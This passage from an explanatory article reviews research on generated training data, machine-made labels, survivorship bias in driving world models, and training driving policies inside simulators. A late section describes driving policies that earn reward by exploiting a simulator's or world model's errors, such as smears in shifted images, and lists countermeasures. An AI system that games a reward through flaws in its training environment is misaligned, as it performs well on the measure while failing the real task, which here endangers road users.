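| 50% | 36.13 |
| 10% | 34.30 |
| 0% | 33.94 |

The detector trained only on generated frames kept 90.28% of the original mAP. The researchers matched training length and tested on real images. When they added the generated frames to all the real ones, they halved the number of epochs, and mAP still rose to 38.60. This test is fairer than most, and it suggests that even new versions of scenes already in the training data help slightly.

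Without the generator, a detector trained on the simulator's own renderings of the same scenes scored only 6.86. *WorkIng* (2026), which presents a dataset of highway construction zones, reports a similar result for simulated data. Detectors trained only on CARLA's simulated work zones had an NDS between 0.97 and 30.36 on real ones, while one detector trained on real drives from elsewhere reached 55.81 in daytime. However, adding the simulated scenes to real recordings did help.

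In the Korean study, only the detector was trained without real images. The generator had learned from real images of the same two districts, including the drives it was redrawing, and the reconstruction relied on existing labels for those drives. A developer entering a new city would need some recordings there first. Results were weaker for scenes that existed only in the simulator. A different detector trained on those scenes reached 29.39 mAP, about 60% of what real recordings from the districts achieved.

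Rare objects were again missing. The reconstruction placed only cars, buses and trucks in the simulator, and Lim and colleagues scored only those three classes. Pedestrians in the original recording were missing from the rendering that guided the generator, and the 90% figure does not cover them. Lim and colleagues also edited a clip so that another car overtakes and stops ahead, but they present it as an early demonstration and did not test whether such clips improve detection.

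### How generated images do harm

Adding artificial data to real training data can make detection worse. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) describes artificial pedestrians with AI-generated textures. SECOND, a 3D detector that works on lidar points, scored 34.4% mAP on pedestrians when trained on A2D2, a set of real recordings, but 27.5% when the training set also included artificial data. Lidar points contain little of a pedestrian's texture, so more variety in clothing may have been the wrong kind of variety for that sensor.

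Generated data can do harm when objects don't match their labels, and the mismatch can be subtler than a box with no object in it. In KITTI, an older driving dataset, the labelled boxes fit around cars differently than they do in data from the CARLA simulator. Marcus, Vogel and colleagues (2025) found in *Synth It Like KITTI* that imitating the way KITTI's boxes are drawn was crucial for precise detection on real lidar scans. They shortened each simulated car's box by 20 centimetres plus a quarter of the gap between the box and the visible points. So even a perfectly accurate simulated label can be wrong for the real dataset a developer uses as a reference.

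Researchers can measure mismatches by running a detector trained on real data on generated copies of labelled scenes. If the objects look realistic and match their labelled positions, the score should hardly change. When Zeng and colleagues regenerated the nuScenes validation scenes, mAP fell from 36.1 to 24.4. They report that the detector kept 82% of its original performance, which is correct for NDS, but it kept only 68% of its mAP. Lim and colleagues found that three detectors kept between 59% and 69% of their mAP. Part of that loss comes from small errors in the rebuilt scenes, so neither experiment separates the effect of misplaced objects from that of an unfamiliar appearance.

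Errors in geometry matter because a detector has to infer distance from a camera image, partly from an object's apparent size, which is inversely proportional to distance. Suppose a generator draws cars 10% too small for their labels. A car labelled as 40 metres away looks like a real car at about 44 metres. A detector that learned how size relates to distance from such images alone would estimate that a real car 40 metres away is only 36 metres away. If the generator drew cars too large, the detector would overestimate the distance to real cars, which is more dangerous.

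Generated images for several cameras must also be consistent with each other, so a truck that spans two views needs the same shape and position in both. Ren and colleagues found much smaller gains for their six-camera detector than for the single-camera version. The six-camera score rose from 0.333 to 0.345 with one generated clip for every two real ones, but only to 0.335 with equal numbers, and in fog it fell below the real-data result. A stricter score that penalises errors in distance fell slightly overall, from 0.221 to 0.219. Inconsistent geometry would produce this pattern, but so could other faults in the multi-camera video.

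A detector can also learn to recognise flaws that the generator leaves in its images. If every inserted motorcycle has slightly blurred edges or lacks a shadow, the detector can use that flaw to identify motorcycles in training but not on the road. The fading benefit of pasted objects after longer training fits this explanation, although Zeng and colleagues didn't test it directly. Tan, B N and Chakravarthi (2025), in *How Real is CARLA's Dynamic Vision Sensor?*, observed the wider problem with simulated data from an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness at each pixel. Their detector did well on tests that consisted mostly of simulated data, but much worse as the share of real data increased.

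Average scores can also hide harm to rare classes. In the Dream4Drive experiment with tripled training, mAP rose by 1.4 points, but the results by class varied:

| Class | AP, real data only | AP, with Dream4Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 36.7 | 40.8 |
| Trailer | 15.4 | 19.0 |
| Construction vehicle | 13.2 | 16.4 |
| Pedestrian | 48.8 | 50.1 |
| Barrier | 63.2 | 62.1 |
| Bicycle | 45.4 | 43.9 |

Large vehicles gained most, while bicycles and barriers lost a little. Bicycles had improved in the shorter runs, so their loss may be due to chance. Unlike the Korean study, this test includes some uncommon objects, but its ten classes don't include wheelchair users, animals or fallen cargo. A generator could stop producing all three without affecting mAP.

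### How a model labels real recordings

Real recordings avoid the faults of generated images, but they need labels. A common approach is to train a large teacher model on a small set that people have labelled, use it offline to label a much larger set, and train a student model on both.

Some teacher models were never trained on the developer's labels. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) used OWLv2 as the teacher, a model that links images with language and can look for objects described in words. The researchers ran it offline on driving recordings and trained small, fast detectors on the boxes it produced. In principle, such a model can label a kind of object that the driving dataset has no label for, if the developer thinks to include it in the search.

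Each machine-made box comes with a confidence score, and the developer keeps only boxes above a threshold. Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection*, give the usual training objective, which in simplified form is

total loss = loss on human labels + λ × loss on machine-made labels with confidence ≥ δ

The loss measures how far the student's output is from the labels. The weight λ determines how much the machine-made labels count, and δ is the threshold. With a high threshold such as 0.9, most of the remaining boxes are correct, but many objects have no box. A lower threshold recovers some of the missing boxes but also lets in more false ones.

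This filter harms rare classes most, because a teacher trained on few examples of a class usually gives it low scores. If a teacher typically assigns 0.95 to a car and 0.6 to a wheelchair user, a threshold of 0.9 keeps the car and removes the wheelchair user, even though the teacher detected both.

Detectors usually treat the parts of an image without boxes as background, so when the box is missing, training penalises the student for correctly reporting the wheelchair user. A larger set of recordings with more wheelchair users then also contains more images that train the student to ignore them.

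Human labels also contain errors, and Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues cite estimates of 10% to 40%. But annotators who work independently often make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, whereas a single teacher model can repeat one mistake across millions of frames.

### A perfect score for a detector that misses 30%

Suppose that a fleet's recordings show 1,000 wheelchair users and the teacher finds 700 of them. The student trains on 700 correct boxes and 300 people labelled as background, and it learns to reproduce the teacher's behaviour exactly. The developer then tests it on new recordings with 100 wheelchair users, after the same teacher has labelled them. The teacher finds 70, and so does the student. Recall is the share of labelled objects that a detector finds:

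measured recall = 70 / 70 = 100%

true recall = 70 / 100 = 70%

A student model that misses three in ten wheelchair users still gets a perfect score if the test labels come from a teacher model that misses the same people. Adding more test recordings labeled by that teacher won't change this.

The test also penalises improvement. If another student finds the same 70 people and 15 of those the teacher missed, its true recall is 85%. But the 15 extra people have no labels, so they count as false alarms, and its measured precision (the share of its detections that match a label) is 70/85, or 82%. The worse student's measured precision is 100%, so a developer who relied on these numbers would choose the worse student.

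Real students don't copy their teachers this exactly. If the teacher's misses are scattered at random, the 700 correct boxes may teach the student enough about wheelchairs to find some of the people the teacher missed. Copying is more likely if the missed people have something in common, for example if the teacher always misses wheelchairs seen from behind. The labels then follow a consistent rule, which neural networks learn easily.

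People can detect the fault with little effort by looking for wheelchair users in the raw recordings. If they find ten, the chance that the teacher detected them all is 0.7^10, or about 3%. Checking the boxes that the teacher drew would never reveal the fault, because the missed wheelchair users have no boxes.

### Reducing inherited errors

Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander (2025), in *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, studied a teacher that depends heavily on its student. They trained detectors on labelled street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset and adapted them to unlabelled images from another dataset, BDD100k. In the standard method, known as Mean Teacher, the teacher is a running average of the student:

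new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × student

Here α is a number just below 1, so the teacher changes slowly. The teacher labels the new images, the student learns from those labels, and the improved student updates the teacher. This works well while the labels are good, but the student can also learn from wrong labels and pass the errors back to the teacher. Lavoie and colleagues warn that such methods can perform poorly when some classes are scarce in the new images.

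To fix this, they separated the labeller from the student. They took DINOv2, a large vision model trained on a much broader collection of images, left it unchanged, and trained a detection component on top of it with the Cityscapes labels. This independent teacher labelled the BDD100k images once, before the student trained on them, and its labels were substantially more accurate than those of a teacher derived from the student. The complete method beat the previous best result on BDD100k by 7.6%, though part of that gain came from also training the student to represent images similarly to DINOv2. The independent teacher knew only the eight object classes labelled in Cityscapes, so it could not label objects of any other class.

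Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues kept the ordinary teacher and changed the data. They pasted cropped examples of rare objects into collages, put at least one rare example in every training batch, and corrected errors in the human labels. They also discarded machine-labelled images in which the teacher had probably missed many objects, but gave rare classes extra weight when choosing which to discard, since an incompletely labelled image may still contain one of the few good examples. Together, these steps improved detection on driving datasets by up to 6%.

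The method for correcting human labels could backfire if the teacher model fails to recognise some kinds of road user. It treats a human label as probably false if none of the teacher's predictions overlaps it, even when predictions with confidence as low as 0.1 are counted. This rule is reasonable for a stray box on an empty road, but it would also remove correct labels of wheelchair users seen from behind if the teacher never recognised them. A developer could avoid this by sending disputed labels for rare classes to a human annotator.

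*Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* describes a different filter, which uses two student networks. Neural networks tend to learn clear patterns before they memorise errors, and two networks with different starting values make somewhat different mistakes, so each student can help the other ignore doubtful boxes. They ignore individual boxes, so the developer doesn't have to discard a whole image because of one bad box. The share of boxes they ignore starts small and increases towards the estimated error rate. This should work well against scattered false boxes, but it can't restore a box that the teacher never drew, and both students may treat a correct label for a very unusual object as an error.

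### When generated images start from machine-made labels

The risks of generated images and machine-made labels can combine. Ren and colleagues generated some of their clips from the maps and boxes of 52,000 real drives that software had labelled. If the software missed a wheelchair user, the generator received an empty stretch of pavement instead. Most variants of the drive would then probably show no wheelchair user, and a rare case would have disappeared from the generated data. The student wouldn't learn to ignore a visible person, though, because the images and labels would agree.

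Ren and colleagues tested these clips on separate human-labelled recordings, which avoids the false perfect score in the example above. Adding the clips to 1,000 real ones raised the detection score by 14.5 points, about as much as 9.3 times as many human-labelled real clips would have. But the comparison omits training a detector directly on the 52,000 real recordings behind the generated clips, which the developer already had, complete with machine-made labels. Doing this for the same number of steps would show how much of the gain came from the generator and how much from the extra drives.

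## Why do driving world models leave out crashes?

Human drivers and safety operators prevent most crashes, so recordings of dangerous moments nearly always end safely. A world model trained on these recordings learns the same pattern and may predict a safe outcome even when a collision is half a second away. Researchers call this survivorship bias. It can arise even when every image and label in the training data is correct.

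Survivorship bias can keep an outcome out of the data even when the situation that leads to it is common. Suppose a fleet records 1,000 occasions on which a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, and the driver brakes in time on all of them. The data then contain no case in which the car keeps going. If a developer uses the world model to predict what would happen if the car did, the most similar examples the model has learned from are ones in which the pedestrian is unharmed. Recording ten times as many drives would only add 9,000 more cases in which the driver brakes in time.

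The bias matters most when the world model determines how other road users move. In OmniDreams, those movements are fixed before the video is generated, so the video generator is less able to change them to avoid a crash.

### A hundred real accidents

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a preprint from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested two existing world models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam recordings from the accident dataset MM-AU. In each recording, the car carrying the camera was involved in the accident. Predictions started about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Each model received one camera image and the path the car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move. It then generated a 25-frame video, which the researchers checked by eye for a collision.

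When started half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. Both did worse when started earlier. The researchers' own model, which they trained on videos of both accidents and ordinary driving, reached 86%. They call it a neutral world model because they want it to favour neither safe nor dangerous outcomes.

Half a second leaves little room for a different ending. Even full braking from 50 km/h on dry asphalt would only cut the distance covered in that time from about seven metres to six. The researchers sorted the collision-free videos by how the crash was avoided:

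- The car left its prescribed path, for example by stopping early. This was the most common case for both Vista and GEM.
- The gap stopped closing, because the other vehicle matched the car's speed or the scene froze. Together with the cases in which the car left its path, this accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes.
- The other road user changed speed or direction.
- The other road user faded out of view.

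In one recording, a van crosses in front of the car and the two collide. In Vista's video the van vanishes, while in GEM's the car stops. In another recording, the car hits the vehicle ahead. In Vista's video that vehicle keeps pace with the car, and in GEM's it accelerates away.

### How much of the gap is survivorship bias?

The gap between 12% and 86% is too large to be chance, but exposure to crashes may not explain all of it. The neutral world model was trained on other videos from MM-AU, so it had learned from this kind of footage as well as from crashes. Its training also gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contain road users. The researchers measured how this weighting affects how well the model follows prescribed movements, but not how it affects collisions. A cleaner experiment would train the same model twice, once with MM-AU's crash clips and once with only its ordinary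 clips.

Poor control of the car's path could also explain some of the avoided crashes. Software estimated the paths from the dashcam video, and a world model may follow them badly for reasons unrelated to danger. If Vista and GEM strayed from the path just as often in ordinary clips, survivorship bias would be a weaker explanation for those cases. The study doesn't report how often they strayed in ordinary clips.

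A single image also doesn't show how fast other road users are moving, so some wrong predictions are unavoidable. Because each model generated only one video per scene, Vista's 9% could mean that it reliably predicts a few of the crashes or that it has a small chance of predicting each one. Generating many videos per scene would distinguish the two.

The researchers judged the videos reasonably carefully, watching them in random order with the models' names hidden, but they did not report how well the judges agreed.

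### Braking or continuing

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* also shows how a missing crash can change a car's decision. The researchers had each world model generate one video for each of two possible paths. Software then detected the road users in the videos, estimated how close they came to the car, and scored each path:

R = S × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

T stands for the safety margin, P for progress and C for comfort, each between 0 and 1. S is 1 if nothing comes within half a metre of the car. Otherwise it is t/8, where t is the number of seconds until something does, so a collision after one second cuts the score by seven-eighths. If the predicted video leaves out the collision, S stays at 1 and the dangerous path keeps its full score. P also depends on the video, because it rewards slowing down only if the model predicts a conflict. A missing crash therefore raises the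 score for continuing and lowers the score for braking.

In one example with a pedestrian crossing, continuing scored 0.06 and braking scored 0.98 based on the neutral world model's videos. With Vista's videos, continuing scored 0.75 and braking 0.59, so the software chose to continue.

The pedestrian was a dummy on a wheeled cart, which the researchers pulled across a van's path in six trials in February and March 2026. A person drove the van at low speed, reaching about 7 to 14 km/h, and the world models never controlled it. From each trial, the researchers picked five moments before the crossing and five during it, and counted the driver's action as the correct one:

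| World model | Correct before the crossing (continue) | Correct during the crossing (brake) |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Neutral world model | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Moments from the same trial are very similar, so this is closer to six observations than to 60. The neutral world model's three errors were all braking just before the dummy began to move. This was fairly harmless here only because the dummy crossed in every trial. Trials in which the dummy waited at the kerb would show whether the model also leads the car to brake for pedestrians who do not cross.

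The researchers ran a larger test on 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. In each scene, two driving policies had proposed different paths. One path scored above 0.9 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1, and the other scored below 0.2. Choosing between them with Vista's videos gave an average score of 0.637, compared with 0.783 for the neutral world model and 0.959 for always choosing the better path. Based on these averages, the better path was chosen in roughly 58% to 66% of scenes with Vista and 77% to 82% with the neutral world model. The neutral world model hadn't trained on NAVSIM or on the dummy recordings, so familiarity with the footage can't explain its lead.

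The neutral world model takes about 23 seconds to generate one video, which is far too slow for use in a moving car. A biased world model can still cause harm when used offline, for example if a developer trains a driving policy inside it.

### Why video-quality scores miss the error

Developers often judge world models by how closely their output resembles real video. A common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It uses an image-recognition network to turn every frame into a list of numbers, then compares the real and generated frames as two groups:

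FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½)^½)

Here μ is the average of the lists, and Σ is their covariance, which describes how they vary. The subscripts r and g stand for real and generated, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better. The Fréchet Video Distance applies the same formula to whole clips.

Neither measure checks whether a particular video ends correctly. Suppose one in 1,000 real clips ends in a crash, but a generator's clips all end safely. If a crash changes a clip's numbers by d, the average shifts by d/1,000, which adds only d²/1,000,000 to the first term. The second term usually changes just as little. If the test set contains no crashes, leaving them out doesn't worsen a model's score at all.

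The Wisconsin researchers computed their quality scores only on ordinary driving, where the neutral world model scored about as well as Vista and GEM or better. The scores therefore did not show how differently the models handle an imminent collision.

### Checking the physics

Some errors that quality scores miss will show up if developers check whether a real vehicle could make the predicted movements. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, propose a protocol with five layers. Four of them examine the inside of the model, including whether it represents quantities such as speed and whether engineers can steer it towards a chosen manoeuvre. The fifth tests the generated paths against physical limits:

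- Total acceleration must not exceed 0.8 g, about the grip of tyres on dry asphalt.
- Sideways acceleration must not exceed 3 m/s², a limit for comfortable motorway driving.
- Sideways jerk, the rate at which sideways acceleration changes, must not exceed 5 m/s³.

The researchers, from the Technical University of Munich and Mercedes-Benz, applied the protocol to small models trained on about 44,600 manoeuvres from German motorways. These models generate a single vehicle's position and speed, not video. The main model looked good by the usual measures. In five of the six types of manoeuvre, the share of generated paths that passed every check was within about five percentage points of the share of real paths that did.

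The exception was crossing several lanes to the left in one movement, which was rare in the training data. Of the real examples, 98.3% stayed within the jerk limit, compared with only 76.6% of the generated ones. A path can break this limit while looking almost right. If a car sways two centimetres to either side once per second, its peak jerk is 0.02 × (2π)³, or about 5 m/s³. The swaying would barely affect a measure of average distance from the true path.

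Mammen and colleagues also tested simpler models, which they built only to demonstrate the protocol. One was a generative adversarial network (GAN), and between 5% and 13% of its paths passed every check. On a second dataset, a standard realism score ranked the GAN above a recurrent model, even though the GAN's share of valid paths was 86 percentage points below the share in real data and the recurrent model's was 65 points below.

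Checks like these would catch only some of the errors in Vista's and GEM's videos. A car that stops from 50 km/h in half a second would need to brake at about 2.8 g, well over the limit. But the checks would miss a vehicle ahead that gently speeds up, because it breaks no physical law, and a van that vanishes, because it leaves no further path to check.

Strict limits could make survivorship bias worse. About 23% of real manoeuvres in which a vehicle crossed several lanes to the right failed at least one check. Emergency swerves and collisions can also exceed limits meant for comfortable driving, so a developer who deleted every path that failed would remove dangerous cases from the data. Mammen and colleagues avoid this by comparing the pass rates of generated and real paths.

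### Can a world model reveal its own errors?

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, looked for warning signs inside the world model. They use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but departs from how the environment really behaves. They trained a model on 200 simulated control tasks, including robot arms and arcade games, and identified three kinds of hallucination:

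- In a *perceptual* hallucination, the model gets the scene wrong before it predicts anything. For example, it may reconstruct an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from its training data.
- In an *action-marginalised* hallucination, the prediction largely ignores the action. To detect this, Hansen and Wang swapped actions between examples and checked whether the prediction error grew.
- In a *scene-diverging* hallucination, something impossible happens as the prediction continues, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

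Vista's and GEM's errors include a car that leaves its prescribed path, which resembles an action-marginalised hallucination, and a van that vanishes, which resembles a scene-diverging one.

Hansen and Wang found three signals that predict such errors without extra labels or training. The first is how much the predicted state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the prediction shifts while the model removes noise from it. The third is how much the results differ when the prediction is repeated with different random noise. Each signal is divided by the amount of motion in the scene.

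On about 9,000 sequences that the model had not trained on, each signal correlated with the error at about 0.80. The signals detected ignored actions with a score of 0.87 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for the amount of motion alone. For diverging scenes, the signals scored 0.92 to 0.94, about the same as motion alone at 0.93.

These signals may not detect survivorship bias. If every dangerous scene in the training data ended safely, repeated predictions might all show a safe ending, and the disagreement signal would stay low. Hansen and Wang didn't test driving, and they leave open whether their findings apply to much larger models or to real robots.

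Their evidence on prevention is more encouraging. They attribute all three kinds of hallucination to gaps in the training data, and found that drawing examples evenly from every task made the model more responsive to actions. They then recorded 50 new attempts at each of ten unfamiliar tasks. Without the new recordings, a planner using the world model scored 0.276 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose to 0.325 when they used a warning signal to choose what to record, and to 0.362 with recordings of people or expert policies. Recordings of random actions lowered it to 0.228. The tests covered only three attempts per task, so small differences could be due to chance, but the choice of recordings seems to matter as much as their number.

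Developers can let a simulated robot fail 50 times wherever its world model is unreliable, but they can't do that with a car on a public road, so they need another source of crash data.

### Adding accidents without excessive braking

Real accident videos are one such source. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, crash clips made up 41% of the training examples, which led to more false collisions. On 50 ordinary clips from MM-AU, the neutral world model generated a collision in four (8%), compared with one each (2%) for Vista and GEM. With so few clips, the neutral world model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. On 100 ordinary clips from nuScenes, no model generated collisions in more than 1%.

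Even these results may overstate the models' ability, because the ordinary MM-AU clips came from the start of accident videos, before anything unusual had happened. A model could do well on both the crash clips and the ordinary clips by predicting a collision whenever another vehicle is very close. Near misses would be a harder test, since they look dangerous but end without contact.

Even a low false-collision rate matters because real collisions are rare. Suppose one prediction in 1,000 starts from a scene that is about to end in a crash. Over 1,000 predictions, a model that predicts 86% of crashes and has a false-collision rate of 8% would produce an average of about 80 false warnings and 0.86 correct ones, so only about 1% of its warnings would be correct. Lowering the false-collision rate to 1% would raise that share to about 8%.

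The high share of crashes in training can itself cause false warnings. If a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, developers can correct its odds of a crash with

real odds = model's odds × [r/(1 − r)] / [m/(1 − m)]

where m is the share of crashes in the training data and r is their share on the road. With m = 0.41 and r = 0.001, a scene to which the model gives a 50% chance of a crash would really have a chance of about 0.14%. This assumes that the crash clips and the ordinary clips are each typical of their kind. Without such a correction, a planner would brake far too often and a simulated crash rate would be too high. Needless braking is also dangerous, since the car behind may not stop in time.

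Training on near misses might help a model distinguish them from crashes, and the neutral world model could generate some. Its developers can draw a box around another road user and prescribe where the box moves, so they can turn one recorded scene into both a crash and a near miss. In tests on 158 nuScenes scenes, sideways shifts in the generated video were about 96% as large as prescribed for vehicles but only 84% for pedestrians. If the developers move a pedestrian's box one metre out of the car's way, the pedestrian in the video moves about 84 centimetres, which could turn an intended near miss into a collision.

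## Can a car learn to drive inside a generated world?

A car can learn to steer inside a generated world well enough to assist drivers on real roads. comma.ai trained a steering policy this way, and its customers used it on about 40,000 trips in 2025. The main benefit seems to be that the policy can practise recovering from its own mistakes, which recordings of good drivers don't allow. The evidence is weaker for policies that learn by trial and error in a generated world, because they can be rewarded for exploiting its faults.

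### Why copying good drivers is not enough

In imitation learning, engineers train a policy to match the actions of recorded human drivers. The recordings mostly show a car near the middle of its lane, pointing along the road. If the policy steers the car half a degree too far to the right at 50 km/h, the car drifts sideways by about 12 centimetres per second and is 60 centimetres off-centre after five seconds. Human drivers rarely let this happen, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and the policy's next action is likely to be worse.

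These errors compound quickly. Suppose a policy makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000 and a drive lasts 100 steps. If the policy always recovers at once, there are 0.1 bad steps per drive on average. If it never recovers, each mistake spoils all the steps that follow, and the average is about

ε × T²/2 = 0.001 × 100²/2 = 5

where ε is the error rate and T the number of steps. That is 50 times as many, and doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the number.

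More recordings of good driving lower ε but add few examples of recovery. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), in which the policy drives and an expert supplies the right action for the situations it gets into. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) adapts this to camera-based driving and collects the corrections around the moments when the expert takes over. Doing this on a public road would mean repeatedly letting a poor policy drift towards the kerb, so developers use a simulator.

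### A world model that supplies the road and the right answer

Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe comma.ai's system. The policy receives camera images and outputs how sharply to turn and how hard to accelerate. It needs a correct action for every situation it reaches, and the world model supplies both the images and those actions:

1. The simulation starts from two seconds of a real drive. The world model also receives one second of the same recording from a few seconds later.
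2. The policy chooses an action. A separate vehicle model calculates where the car would go, allowing for effects such as wind and delayed steering.
3. The world model generates what the camera would see from the new position.
4. The world model also predicts a path from that position to the one in the later part of the recording. The vehicle model converts this path into the action that the policy should have taken.
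5. The cycle repeats until the simulation reaches the later part of the recording. Training then adjusts the policy to match the suggested actions.

The later part of the recording makes recovery possible because it shows where a human driver ended up. The suggested path leads back there even if the policy has drifted towards the edge of the lane. Goff and colleagues report that without this part of the recording, the suggested paths didn't bring the car back.

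Giving the video generator future frames also has drawbacks. In one published example, a traffic light in the generated video turns green because it is green in those frames. This hardly matters for steering, but if the policy also controlled speed, the suggested actions could depend on a light change that the policy cannot foresee. Every simulation also leads towards a moment that a real driver reached, almost always safely, so the policy gets little or no experience of crashes.

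### The policy with the lowest error drove worst

Goff and colleagues trained one policy on recordings alone and another in the generated world. A third practised with real images that software had shifted to the car's new viewpoint, using estimated distances. They then tested all three in MetaDrive, a hand-written simulator in which none of them had trained:

| | Recordings only | Shifted real images | World model |
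|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-centring tests passed | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Lane changes completed | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open-loop error on real recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

A developer who relied on the open-loop test would have chosen the policy trained only on recordings, which failed 19 of the 24 lane-centring tests. Those tests started the car with small offsets, which were rare in the recordings.

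The policy trained on shifted images did as well as the one trained in the generated world, so the gain came from practising in a closed loop, not from generated video as such. Image shifting treats the rest of the scene as static, handles reflections badly at night, and usually works only within about four metres of the recorded position. A world model could overcome these limits, but the MetaDrive tests didn't show whether it does better in those cases.

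*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that practice matters. The team took a newer version of openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, and trained it further in scenes reconstructed from real drives. The original model failed 247 of 433 test scenes, partly because it was not designed to turn at junctions. Extra training on human recordings reduced the failures to 91, and closed-loop practice reduced them to about 35.

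Most of the second reduction came from better steering. Cases in which the car left the road or its route fell from 56 to 16, and side contacts and unclassified failures fell from 20 to 4, while front collisions stayed at 15. The training corrected only the car's path, not its speed, which seems to be why it mainly improved steering.

Gao and colleagues also compared open-loop and closed-loop scores. Of the driving policies they tested, DrivoR scored highest on one version of the open-loop NAVSIM benchmark, with 93.7 out of 100, but it scored only 0.349 out of 1 in the closed-loop test. Their own policy scored 88.5 on NAVSIM and 0.907 in the closed-loop test. The closed-loop score is somewhat inflated because they used those 433 scenes to refine their method. But on HUGSIM, a separate closed-loop benchmark that they did not train on, their policy scored 0.460, compared with 0.182 for the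 original model.

### Forty thousand supervised trips

comma.ai released the two policies that had practised in a closed loop to about 500 users and collected data for roughly two months. The world-model version covered 40,026 trips and was engaged for 52% of the distance and 30% of the time. The version trained on shifted images covered 47,047 trips, with 48% and 28%.

This is good evidence that a policy trained on generated images can work with real cameras on real roads, but much weaker evidence that it is safe. The policy only steered, while a conventional cruise-control system controlled the speed using radar and a detector for the vehicle ahead. A driver supervised and could take over at any time. People may also leave a system engaged despite its mistakes, or switch it off for reasons unrelated to safety. Data on crashes, or on cases in which the driver had to correct the steering,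 would be more informative, but Goff and colleagues don't report it.

If the system covered 52% of the distance in 30% of the time, the cars moved about 2.6 times as fast with it on as with it off. People therefore probably did much of their driving with the system on motorways and other fast roads, where steering is simpler than in a city. The four-point lead over the other version is weak evidence that the world model is better, since Goff and colleagues don't say that they assigned the versions at random.

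### Exploiting a simulator's errors

A policy can do well in a simulator by relying on the simulator's errors. Images shifted to show the view from a new position contain smears and gaps that grow as the car moves away from its recorded position. A policy can learn to judge from the smears how far it has strayed and which way to steer. This skill is useless on a real road, where there are no smears.

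To discourage such shortcuts, Goff and colleagues limited the information that the policy's image network passes on to about 700 bits. They did this by adding random noise to the network's output during training. Each number in the output can then carry at most

½ × log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio) bits

If the signal is three times as strong as the noise, each number can carry at most one bit. The limit is meant to make the network keep the lane's position and drop the fine detail of the smears. A tight limit could also remove useful detail, such as a small object far ahead. Goff and colleagues added the limit because shifted images have faults, and they don't report how either policy performs without it.

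The generated world has a different weakness, which is that errors build up over many frames. To counter this, Goff and colleagues added noise to the earlier frames in 30% of the world model's training examples, but labelled those frames as clean. This step, which they call essential, taught the model to produce a good next frame from flawed earlier ones.

It did not remove every error. When Goff and colleagues commanded the simulated car to move 50 centimetres sideways, the generated video showed a smaller movement on average across 1,500 simulations. If a commanded shift of 50 centimetres looked like 40, a policy could learn to answer a visible offset of 40 centimetres with a correction meant for 50, and steer slightly too hard on the road. The error was evidently too small to make the policy fail the lane-centring tests.

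*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats the problem mathematically. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect. A world model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_model(π) > J_model(π′) but J_real(π) < J_real(π′)

In other words, π is better than the other policy in the generated world but worse in the real one. The paper proves that if a developer considers a broad enough range of policies, such a pair exists for practically every world model in which the policies don't all rank exactly as they do in reality. However, the difference in reward may be tiny, and training may never find the pair.

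The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a length of simulation within which serious reversals cannot occur. A simplified version of the argument shows why length matters. Suppose the reward is between 0 and 1 at each step, and the model's prediction goes wrong with probability at most δ per step. After t steps, something has gone wrong with probability at most tδ, so over T steps the expected total reward is off by at most about

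δ × T²/2

With δ = 0.001, the error can reach 0.2 points out of a possible 20 after 20 steps, but 5 out of 100 after 100 steps. It can grow with the square of the simulation's length, as a policy's own mistakes do. To be sure that one policy is really better than another, a developer needs a lead of more than twice this error, which is easier to achieve in short simulations.

### Learning by trial and error in Xiaomi's world

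comma.ai's policy copies suggested actions, which limits how far it can exploit the world model. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries different actions and training favours those that earn the most reward, including any that do so only because the simulator is wrong.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* describes this kind of training, which Xiaomi's engineers applied to an existing driving policy in a closed loop. The reward is a weighted sum of terms for progress, staying on the road, comfort and avoiding collisions. One term penalises getting too close to a collision:

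penalty = max(0, min(1, (3 − t)/1.5))

Here t is the number of seconds until a collision would occur. There is no penalty at three seconds or more, half the penalty at 2.25 seconds, and the full penalty at 1.5 seconds or less.

The simulator calculates these terms from the map and the vehicles' positions, not from the video, so the policy still receives the penalty for hitting a car that the world model fails to draw. However, this may penalize the policy for a collision it had no way to predict.

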